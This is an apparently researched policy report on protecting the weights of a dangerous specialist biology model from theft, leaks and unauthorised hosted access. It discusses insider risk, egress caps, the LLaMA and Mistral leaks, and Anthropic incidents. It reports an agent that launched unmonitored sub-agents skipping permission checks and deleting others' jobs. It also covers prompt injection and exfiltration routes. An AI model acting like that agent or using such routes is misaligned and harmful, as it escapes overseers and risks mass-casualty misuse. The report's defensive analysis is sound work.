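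The lower recommendation also depends on an assumption about who would steal the weights. Precautions against opportunistic theft would not stop a skilled criminal group, which might sell or publish the weights, and the people with undergraduate degrees would then have them. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that weight theft will not make such people significantly more dangerous. That argument would be difficult to make for a model with no filter, no hosted safeguards and a public copy, so the recommendation probably implies more security than its one example suggests.

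Other developers set different security standards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended security around RAND's SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which does not use RAND's levels, requires a list of security controls for models with "High" capability. Under the framework, OpenAI will halt development of a model with "Critical" capability until it has worked out what controls would be enough.

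The law is less specific. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires each signatory to choose which attackers its security should withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the code leaves much of the judgement about state attackers to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft by people inside or outside the company, but sets no minimum level of security. Neither has a separate rule for unfiltered specialist models.

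### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, said that neither was fully at SL3 and that SL3 itself is "well below what you need" against a state like China.

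The reviews do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check which measures were missing. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because outside reviewers can study a company's policies and talk to former staff, but may not know whether a control works or even exists, so they could have missed strengths as easily as weaknesses.

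Even so, Anthropic's own account is close to the newspaper's. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that it did not yet protect its more capable models, from Claude Opus 4 upwards, well enough. It put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws out of scope, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It also said it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

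Anthropic set out the same limits in more detail in its risk report of February 2026. ASL-3 aims to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's third class includes insiders, so a company that does not claim to stop well-placed insiders is not claiming all of SL3. That fits the description "at or just below" quite well, although a company's defences can be better than it promises.

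*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also puts frontier companies at broadly SL3. It mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of the company's technology. Much less is public about OpenAI's current defences than about Anthropic's, so the estimate for OpenAI relies more on the unpublished reviews.

Anthropic lists ten notable controls. Several make a stolen login less useful. Staff sign in with physical security keys that do not work on fake websites, and only from company-approved devices. The most powerful cloud accounts require a fresh login every hour and reject sensitive commands from outside approved networks. Other controls limit what an intruder can do once inside. Employees' machines run only approved software, barriers separate parts of the network, and cloud rules prevent anyone from writing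 the weights to storage outside the protected area. Anthropic also monitors centrally for unusual behaviour. The remaining two controls require two people to approve access to the weights and limit outgoing data.

This is a respectable list, and a criminal group would have to get past several of the controls. But the public cannot tell how completely Anthropic applies them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The redaction is reasonable because publishing a list of gaps would help attackers, but it means the company's partners and critics must take much of the protection on trust.

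Security may not improve faster than the threat. Anthropic expects to become more exposed as it adds computing sites with uneven security, and expects attackers to improve faster than defences. It also thinks closing the easier routes to a model makes theft more attractive. Both companies are recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require more of them.

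The security of a specialist model depends more on how well the company protects that particular file than on the company's average security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some companies to protect weights at SL4 and techniques at a lower level, and a company could likewise protect one model at a higher level than another. A developer at SL3 overall might exceed that level for one isolated system with a few dozen staff. But it would be building its first SL4 system to protect its most sensitive file, with employees and suppliers it had chosen under SL3 rules.

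### Insiders

Many defences against outsiders do little against an employee who works with the weights, because that person already has an approved laptop, a valid security key and a good reason to be on the network.

Two-person approval is the main control against insider theft. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to model weights needs a second employee to approve the request, so a lone thief has to deceive a colleague, recruit one, or get around the approval system. But Anthropic does not promise that its ASL-3 security standard will stop sophisticated insiders, which it defines as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers almost everyone two-person approval is meant to restrain, including the people best placed to steal the weights. The control should still help against them.

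Approval also works badly when it becomes routine. Anthropic's February report describes this problem in a different system, in which employees approve commands before Claude runs them on their computers. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak even against simple disguises, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for access to the weights are presumably rarer, and people may take them more seriously. A specialist model has an advantage here, because a team that receives two requests a month can question both properly.

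The best-known case of theft by an AI company's employee involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to US prosecutors, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year from May 2022 while working with technology companies in China. He copied material into the notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make him appear present. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

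Ding took trade secrets about Google's chips and the software that runs them, but no model weights. His method would not have worked for a frontier model of several terabytes, which is far larger than a collection of documents. It is more worrying for a small specialist model or an add-on of less than a gigabyte, which is closer to that size. Google did not catch him until late 2023, well over a year after his first uploads.

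AI agents add a risk that RAND's third class was not written to cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake and has since added controls that would very probably have blocked it. If an agent had only copied a file, no such damage would have revealed it. Keeping agents away from the specialist's weights would be easier than monitoring the agents, though researchers used to working with agents would find it slow.

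The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a stricter standard for insiders, recommending that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers be unable to misuse a model in a way that significantly helps cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic applies this standard to models that can automate AI research and sets no equivalent for its two biology thresholds. A developer that wanted the same protection for an unfiltered biology model would have to adopt it voluntarily.

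### Cloud companies and other suppliers

Anthropic serves its main commercial models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Some employees of a cloud company can physically reach the machines that run the weights or change the software on those machines. People have disagreed about whether Anthropic's security promises cover these employees.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that weights are only as secure as the companies whose computers they run on. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, and Habryka thought this had to include espionage by a cloud company itself, which Anthropic probably could not stop. Anthropic replied that it applies the same protections in the cloud as elsewhere and had made no exceptions.

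Anthropic defines an "insider" by access to systems that process the weights, without saying who employs the person. If the definition covers the cloud company's engineers, Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments do not include stopping them. If it does not, they count as outsiders who may be corporate spies, and Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from most such people, even on hardware that their own employer controls. The practical risk is the same under either reading. A technician at a distant data centre may have as good an opportunity to steal the weights as a vetted employee of the developer, although the developer did not choose the technician.

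Confidential computing hardware would reduce this risk by keeping the weights encrypted while in use, so a technician with access to the machine would see only scrambled data. The owner of the weights would then have to trust the chipmaker instead of the cloud company. The protection also has to cover every chip used to run the model, so a small specialist that fits on one or a few chips would be simpler to protect than a large model that needs many.

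A developer could also limit the number of suppliers. Anthropic offers Claude Gov only through Amazon's classified clouds, and every user needs at least a Secret clearance and an approved network. A specialist biology model could run under similar conditions, but many of the people who need it, including university virologists and vaccine companies abroad, would be unable to use it. A developer that ran the model on its own machines would avoid the cloud companies and the clearances but would still depend on whoever made the chips, wrote the software and guarded the building.

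### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data, like the one Anthropic uses, protects weights only if the file is large. RAND assumes that frontier models will keep growing, which would make copying easier to monitor or prevent, but a specialist model may be much smaller.

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 116 days to steal. The 14-gigabyte models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would take about 39 hours, short enough to finish over a weekend.

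The table repeats the calculation for other files. In the third column, the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each one less precisely, which often reduces quality only modestly. The last column uses the tighter allowance of 600 megabytes a day (about 7 kilobytes a second) from the earlier example of a service for 1,000 scientists.

| File | At 100 KB a second | The same, after compression to a quarter | At 600 MB a day, uncompressed |
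|---|---|---|---|
| Virology add-on, 0.7 GB | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 28 hours |
| Small specialist, 14 GB | 39 hours | 10 hours | 23 days |
| Largest ESM3 protein model, 196 GB | 23 days | 6 days | 11 months |
| Frontier model, 1 TB | 116 days | 29 days | 4.6 years |
| Kimi K3, 5.6 TB | 1.8 years | 5.3 months | 26 years |

Slowing a theft helps the developer only if the developer notices it in time. A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out legitimate users, and someone would probably investigate. A more patient thief might take 5% of it, hoping to go unnoticed. With an allowance of 100 kilobytes a second, this thief would need more than six years to copy the 1-terabyte model. The developer would have replaced the model many times by then, so the thief would have to keep starting again. Copying the 14-gigabyte model would take 32 days.

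A defence that depends on spotting a faint signal within a month leaves little room for error, because a month is not long compared with known incidents. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had been using models they were not supposed to access, through a path that had been open for several weeks (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic may watch its weights more closely than those accounts.

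The developer can compensate for a small model file by setting a lower cap on outbound data. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second allows 8.6 gigabytes a day, enough to send 100,000 words each to more than 14,000 people, which is more than a service with 1,000 users needs. A protein model could need even less, since its useful output may be only a list of numbers. If 1,000 scientists each requested 10,000 scores a day, at four bytes a score, the output would total 40 megabytes a day. Copying a 14-gigabyte model at that rate would take almost a year.

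The cap only works if it covers every connection, including backups, remote maintenance and the tools engineers use to fix faults. It also has to count the model's ordinary answers, because a thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in them. Such a cap is difficult to enforce for a public model, because its developer regularly sends new copies of the weights to data centres around the world, and a thief might disguise a theft as one of these transfers. If the specialist model stays at one site, there is no legitimate reason to send its weights elsewhere, so any large outgoing transfer is grounds for cutting the connection.

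For a small specialist model, an employee carrying the file out on a drive is probably a greater danger than a slow theft over the network. Locked server rooms, disabled ports, searches at the door and a rule that nobody enters alone would help, and they are practical for a single room but not for a worldwide network of data centres. The developer would still have to trust the people who hold the keys and repair the machines.

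## What sending the weights to outside institutions adds to the risk

A developer that keeps its specialist model in one guarded room has to trust the people who work there. If it also sends the weights to a university or government laboratory, it has to trust that institution's physical security and staff, whom it neither hired nor supervises. Two well-known leaks of model weights, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, happened after the companies had shared the files with outsiders.

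### Why an institution might want its own copy

The need to send weights to outside institutions is clearest in classified work. Many classified networks are air-gapped (not connected to the internet), so their users cannot send questions to a developer's servers. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal, runs its supercomputers as a closed system of this kind, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The supercomputers can therefore use only models installed on the lab's own machines.

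Hospitals have similar worries about patient records but more ways to deal with them. Sandia National Laboratories, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted its staff to be able to ask ChatGPT sensitive but unclassified questions. According to its *SandiaAI chat*, the laboratory set up a separate instance in its own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of just buying a corporate licence. A hospital could probably protect its records in much the same way without holding the weights.

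Researchers may want the weights so that others can repeat their work, since a hosted model can change or disappear between experiments. They may also want to look inside the model. Meta gave a similar reason for sharing its LLaMA models in 2023, arguing in a blog post quoted in *Meta AI language model LLaMA leak online misuse* that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand how large models work and to fix problems such as bias. For an unfiltered biology model, this argument applies to people who study the model itself, such as a team testing its resistance to tampering. A virologist who wants help with an experiment has much less need to see the weights.

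Some customers also want independence from the developer. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A customer that held the weights could fine-tune the refusals away itself, and it would keep the model if the developer changed its terms or went out of business. But the developer could not withdraw the model if the customer misused it.

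### How the risk grows with the number of copies

Suppose a site has a 5% chance of losing its copy of the weights in any one year. It has a 95% chance of keeping the copy safe that year, and a 0.95⁵ chance, or about 77%, of keeping it safe for five years. The chance that several sites all keep their copies safe is the product of their separate chances. This gives:

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (site 1's chance of keeping the weights safe × site 2's chance × site 3's chance, and so on)

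If a developer holds the only copy and has a 2% chance of losing it each year, its chance of a loss within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Adding ten outside sites, each with a 5% annual chance of loss, raises the five-year chance of at least one loss to 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.95⁵⁰), or about 93%. On average, about two of the ten sites would lose their copies. The table gives the five-year chance of at least one loss for other cases, all of which include the developer's 2% annual risk.

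| Outside sites | Each at 1% a year | Each at 2% a year | Each at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 45% | 67% | 93% |

The rates in the table are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. At these rates, keeping the total for ten partners down to 15% would require each partner to have an annual risk of about 0.12%, roughly a sixteenth of the developer's own. A university is unlikely to be sixteen times better than the developer at guarding weights.

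The calculation also assumes that losses at different sites are independent, which they probably would not be. If all ten sites ran the same software, a single flaw could expose every copy at once. Losses would then tend to happen together, leaving more periods with no loss at all. In the extreme case, where the ten sites always fail together, they are no more likely to suffer a loss than one site, and the total risk falls from 93% to 30%.

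Extra sites may not attract extra attackers either. An intelligence agency with ten sites to choose from might break into only one, which would lower the average risk per site. But it would presumably choose the easiest, so the weakest partner matters most. If nine sites each have a 1% annual risk and the tenth, perhaps a small laboratory with one overworked administrator, has a 20% risk, the total risk over five years is 81%. Refusing the tenth site would lower it to 42%.

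These totals can be used as q in the earlier formula for the share of the filter's protection that survives, 1 − q × r, where q is the chance of a theft and r is the share of would-be misusers whom the copy reaches. If a stolen copy reaches half of them, 95% of the protection survives on average when only the developer holds the weights. With ten partners, each with a 5% chance of theft a year, 53% survives.

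### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta released LLaMA, a set of language models, in February 2023. That June, US Senator Hawley and a colleague noted in a letter to the company that Meta had let approved researchers download LLaMA instead of running it as a central service (Hawley, 2023). Meta approved the researchers case by case, according to CyberScoop.

The arrangement lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on March 3 someone posted the model as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Some 4chan users soon said they had the model running on their own computers.

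The leak should have been easy to trace. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, which Meta used to track down leakers. Several days later, Meta had taken no visible action and the torrent was still available. Someone had submitted a request to add a torrent link to the project's official page. Meta could perhaps have punished the leaker, but it could not get the file back. In their letter, the senators asked what Meta had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could obtain the model.

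*Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, points out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's rules. Stanford researchers, for example, held back the weights of a LLaMA version they had fine-tuned to follow instructions while they discussed the matter with Meta. A leak of a specialist biology model would likewise help bad actors but not vetted scientists, who already have access.

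The second leak came from a customer. In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan, and users guessed that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made the model quickly to start working with a few selected customers.

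The leaked copy was quantised (compressed) and carried a hidden watermark, which presumably helped Mistral work out which customer the copy came from. Even an outdated copy in a partner's hands can be well worth taking. Mensch called the leaked model old, and Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time.

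Mistral doesn't seem to have tried hard to suppress the leaked model. An anonymous commenter in *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about the upload, wrote that the company seemed not to care and compared removing a leaked model to trying to unsee a spoiler. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of the company's attitude, but the comparison is fair.

These two leaks can't be used to estimate how often partners lose weights, because nobody has counted the companies that shared weights without a leak. Meta and Mistral were also sharing general language models, so they had less reason for caution than a developer would with a model that could explain how to make dangerous viruses. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly".

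Still, a limit on outgoing data at the developer's own site would have stopped neither leak, since each company had sent the file out deliberately. Both copies also ended up in public, where r in the formula is highest. Known cases are bound to overrepresent public leaks, because a partner's employee who quietly sold a copy to a foreign government would probably never make the news. But some employees clearly do want to share a model with the world, and each new partner adds more people who might do so.

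### The installation at Los Alamos

OpenAI took far more care when it sent a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The lab announced the agreement in January 2025, along with a plan to put the model on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. That May, Vox reports, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Hand delivery left no network transfer for hackers to intercept.

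Scientists at Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore share the Venado supercomputer and can reach o3 from their desktop computers. They first used the model for a wide range of science. By late August 2025 it was running on the classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed guarding against biological threats among its planned uses. The arrangement is therefore already similar to hosting a specialist model for vetted biosecurity work, although o3 is a general model.

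An air gap keeps out hackers but also cuts off the developer's remote access, so OpenAI presumably cannot watch questions as they come in, update a classifier or switch the model off. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes selective review of how the laboratories would use its models and a role for OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Beyond that, OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory's own guards and monitoring.

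Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several research projects that had been using it. Vox gives this as one big reason why Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified work.

No leak from Los Alamos has become public, and the laboratory has since reported growing use of the models. This is encouraging but is weak evidence about the annual risk, because even a site with a 5% risk each year would have a more than 90% chance of getting through its first 18 months without a loss.

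Few universities or hospitals could copy the arrangement. Los Alamos has about 18,000 employees, a fenced campus and a 44,000-square-foot computing hall. A small specialist model would not need one of its supercomputers, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and last only three to five years, because a 14-gigabyte file fits in the memory of a single high-end chip. Guards, cleared staff and a closed network would be harder to provide. Students and visiting researchers come and go at a university, and a hospital depends on equipment that exchanges data with outside suppliers at all hours.

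Either could put an isolated computer in a locked room. For a small model, this would be much safer than giving researchers a download link, because it would stop most remote attacks. Guarding against insiders would still require daily searches and supervision, even though perhaps only a dozen scientists use the machine.

### Giving a partner weights it cannot read

Confidential computing, the encryption hardware that can protect weights from a cloud company's staff, could also protect them from a partner's staff. The developer would send an encrypted file and hold on to the key. The transfer might then work as follows:

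1. The partner's server starts in a protected mode, in which the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the server's own operating system and administrators never hold.
2. The hardware produces a signed report of what it is and which software it is running. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The developer checks the report and releases the key only if everything matches what it approved.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area and answers questions without showing anyone the file.

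*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with these protections on current Intel and Nvidia chips. The protections cover the weights, users' questions and the answers, in memory and while moving between chips.

Such a system could give the developer back some of the control it loses by sending out a copy. The developer could approve only software that includes its classifiers, so a partner could not run the model without them. It could also make the key expire every month, which would let it cut off a partner that broke the rules. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry in each new key, but that seems a small burden for a laboratory that receives its weights by hand delivery.

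The main weakness of these protections is that someone with physical access to a server can defeat them. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed this in October 2025. Experts disagree about how much of a failure this is. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that such hardware is supposed to stop exactly this threat. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the technology as a defence against attackers who control the software, and notes that recent designs have traded resistance to physical attack for speed.

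On either view, the developer still has to trust whoever houses the machine. *CloakLM* (2026) raises the same concern about other firms' data centres, but it is more serious with a partner institution, which owns the building and may leave the server unattended for years. Confidential computing should therefore work well against a curious administrator or a remote hacker, but it offers much less protection against a determined employee with time alone in the server room.

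Better hardware for protecting weights may become available. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked the most important work in AI security, placing confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. The module still has to be designed and built, so a partner that wants the weights now cannot buy one.

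Encryption also does nothing to stop an approved user from distilling the model.

### Tracing a leaked copy

A watermark can help the developer find out which partner lost the weights. The simplest kind is a code in a file that accompanies the model, but a careful leaker can delete it. A mark in the weights themselves should be harder to remove. To make one, the developer changes the weights differently for each recipient, by too little to affect the answers, and records who received which version.

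Putting a different mark in each partner's copy still has limits. Two partners could compare their copies, find where they differ, and alter those places. Fine-tuning or compression might also make the mark harder to detect. If a hacker stole a copy, the mark would show which partner lost it but not who stole it.

Watermarks probably help most by deterring leaks. Someone like the employee who leaked Mistral's model has a job and a reputation to lose, and might have behaved differently knowing that the company could trace the copy. The risk of being traced would not deter a foreign intelligence service. After a leak, tracing still allows the developer to stop sending updates to the partner responsible and warn others who use the same security.

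Contracts could make a partner liable if its copy of the weights gets out, which would give its management a reason to spend money on security. But no university could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the threat of a ruinous bill might tempt an institution to keep quiet about a suspected theft or leak. A developer would do better to set a heavier penalty for late reporting than for the theft or leak itself.

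### What pathogen laboratories can show about vetted partners

Many of the institutions that might ask for an unfiltered biology model already guard dangerous pathogens or toxins. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with those that could pose a severe threat to health or agriculture, such as anthrax and Ebola. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered institutions, 36% of them academic, and 8,902 people with permission to handle the material.

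To register, an institution must list everyone who will have access and pass an inspection. The FBI checks each person's records, and approval lasts three years. Regulators carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and turned away 18 people whom the law bars from access. They can suspend or revoke an institution's registration, or refer it to other agencies for civil penalties or criminal investigation. No similar system exists for model weights. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among their priorities, though some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such audits.

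Institutions must report three kinds of incident immediately. Their reports for 2024 were as follows:

| Incident | What it means | Reports in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone took material without authorisation | 0 |
| Loss | The institution could not account for material | 9 |
| Release | A worker was exposed, or material got past the main containment barriers | 273 |

A year without a theft at 230 institutions suggests that the 5% annual risk in the earlier example may be too pessimistic for vetted laboratories, but it does not show that the risk is negligible. If each institution had a 1.3% chance of a theft each year, there would still be no thefts at any of the 230 in about one year in 20. At 1.3% a year, ten institutions would have a 48% chance of at least one theft in five years.

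The nine losses give a higher figure. If each happened at a different institution, about 4% of institutions had one, which is close to the 5% in the example. But failing to account for material is much less serious than having it stolen, and some of these cases may have been record-keeping errors. The programme referred all nine to the FBI.

Releases were far more common, but none made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory. The figures show that vetted, inspected institutions have accidents regularly, and that pathogen laboratories can usually contain them. Doctors can treat an exposed worker, and the laboratory can clean a contaminated room. A developer has no comparable remedy once the weights are on a torrent site.

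Thefts of weights would also be easier to commit and harder to detect. A partner that keeps the weights on a connected server is exposed to hackers all over the world, whereas a vial of anthrax has to be stolen in person. A stolen vial would be missing from the freezer, but someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a partner could truthfully report no known thefts for years after losing the weights. A scientist could also take a trace of a culture unnoticed and grow more of it, but would still have to carry it out and keep it alive.

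The difference between pathogens and weights is clearest when an institution no longer needs them. An institution that leaves the programme, as three did in 2024, has to document that it has destroyed all its pathogens and toxins or transferred them to another registered institution. A partner that no longer needed a specialist model could delete the weights in front of an inspector, but the inspector couldn't be sure that nobody had copied them first.

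## What hosted-only access prevents and what it leaves open

A developer that offers only hosted access to its specialist model never sends out the weights, so it does not have to trust partners to delete their copies. A virologist in another country can question the model, but only the answers leave the developer's servers. This prevents the kind of leak that Meta and Mistral suffered. However, the developer's own copy can still be stolen, and events at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 show several ways to get answers from a hosted model without permission.

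### How hosting controls each request

A hosted service can check a request at several points:

1. The user signs in, and the server checks that the account belongs to an approved person or institution.
2. A classifier reads the question, and the server may refuse it or pass it to a weaker model.
3. The model writes an answer, which a classifier may check as well.
4. The server sends back the text and keeps a record of the exchange.
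5. Software compares the records over days or weeks, looking for patterns that no single request would reveal. If it finds one, the developer can suspend the account.

The developer can also change these checks for many users at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, with Fable 5.1, the company stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for making the model reveal its private reasoning. A laboratory running its own copy would get such a protection only if it chose to install it.

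Hosting reduces risk most when the weights would otherwise be copied to many sites. In the earlier example with ten outside sites, it would cut the five-year chance of a loss from 93% to the developer's own 10%. The developer's real risk may be higher than the illustrative 10%, since the leading developers appear to be at or just below SL3.

Classifiers are less useful on a specialist model than on a public one because they have to allow most of what vetted users ask. In two of the five biology cases that Anthropic published in September, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins. The classifier mostly let them continue, as Anthropic intended, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for getting around its regional restrictions. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and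 that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology abilities.

Identity checks verify the account holder, who may not be the person using the model. In another of the five cases, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic would have learned nothing about this customer by checking the reseller's passport. Thieves can also pose as a legitimate customer. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters hacking group stole companies' API keys, which are passwords that let software query a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

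Someone could also gain access through a vetted scientist's own software. If an AI agent reads web pages, an attacker can try to take control of it by hiding instructions in a page, a technique called prompt injection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers this risk for agents that are exempt from the company's biology classifiers, and Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely to give anyone meaningful help with a weapon. Part of the argument is that criminals could already profit from hijacking agents to get free computing, yet no large operation of this kind seems to have succeeded. This argument is weaker for a specialist model, because someone who wants its knowledge might need to hijack only one agent.

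### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. When the company announced the model in April 2026, it offered access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could secure their systems. A small group of outsiders gained access to the model the same day, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

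The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. According to The Next Web, it then guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Its members used the model regularly but reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them.

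Anthropic's August risk report appears to describe the same episode. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, whose workers produce and grade training examples, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. According to The Next Web, the key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking biology answers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

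No published account appears to confirm that the two stories describe one incident, but both describe an intrusion in April that involved a contractor's systems instead of Anthropic's main service. In both, the intruders could reportedly reach other Anthropic models. The Discord group got in earlier in April and was still using Mythos Preview when Bloomberg published its story on April 21, which is consistent with an exposure of about two weeks. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that unauthorised users exploited contractors' shared accounts and API keys.

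Two details fit less well with a single incident. Bloomberg's contractor evaluated models, whereas the August report attributes the failure to data-labelling companies, although one company could do both jobs. On April 23, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group still had access, which is hard to reconcile with a 90-minute response unless the information was out of date. A single incident is still the likelier explanation, so counting both accounts would probably count one failure twice.

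Anthropic took 90 minutes to respond after somebody told it about the intrusion, but the intruders had already had access to the model for about two weeks. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had legitimate access, and that each person added made a leak more likely. He also thinks that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess.

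The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers distillation by far the most worrying thing someone could have done with the key. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the model trained on them improves at high-risk tasks. A simple program with a single key could collect 10,000 in two weeks by gathering one about every two minutes. There is no sign that anyone did this. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview.

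### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic's August report describes a separate and much larger failure on the company's human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to Claude and rate its answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

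Outside companies had vetted these workers. Anthropic admitted that many of the companies could not have screened out even the less skilled of the attackers its biology policy is meant to stop. It thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these companies.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic's reviewers received no warnings. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the retained transcripts for harmful biology in users' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read some of them. The numbers below come from The Next Web.

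| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None mentioned |
| Red-teamers, whose job was to provoke harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations about potentially dual-use subjects. This is good evidence that requests for weapons were not common on the platforms, but weaker evidence that there were none. Anthropic itself thought that a red-teaming job would have suited an attacker, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-team transcripts (8%). If ten of the 378 came from someone with real plans, a random sample of 30 would miss all ten about 43% of the time. Sonnet 5 could also have overlooked a careful user whose questions each seemed harmless.

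Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes that substantial help with a weapon takes repeated use over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months, so a patient worker could have spread a project over many short conversations. Mowshowitz also doubts that an attacker needs sustained help. If one missing piece of knowledge is holding up a project, a single good answer might be enough.

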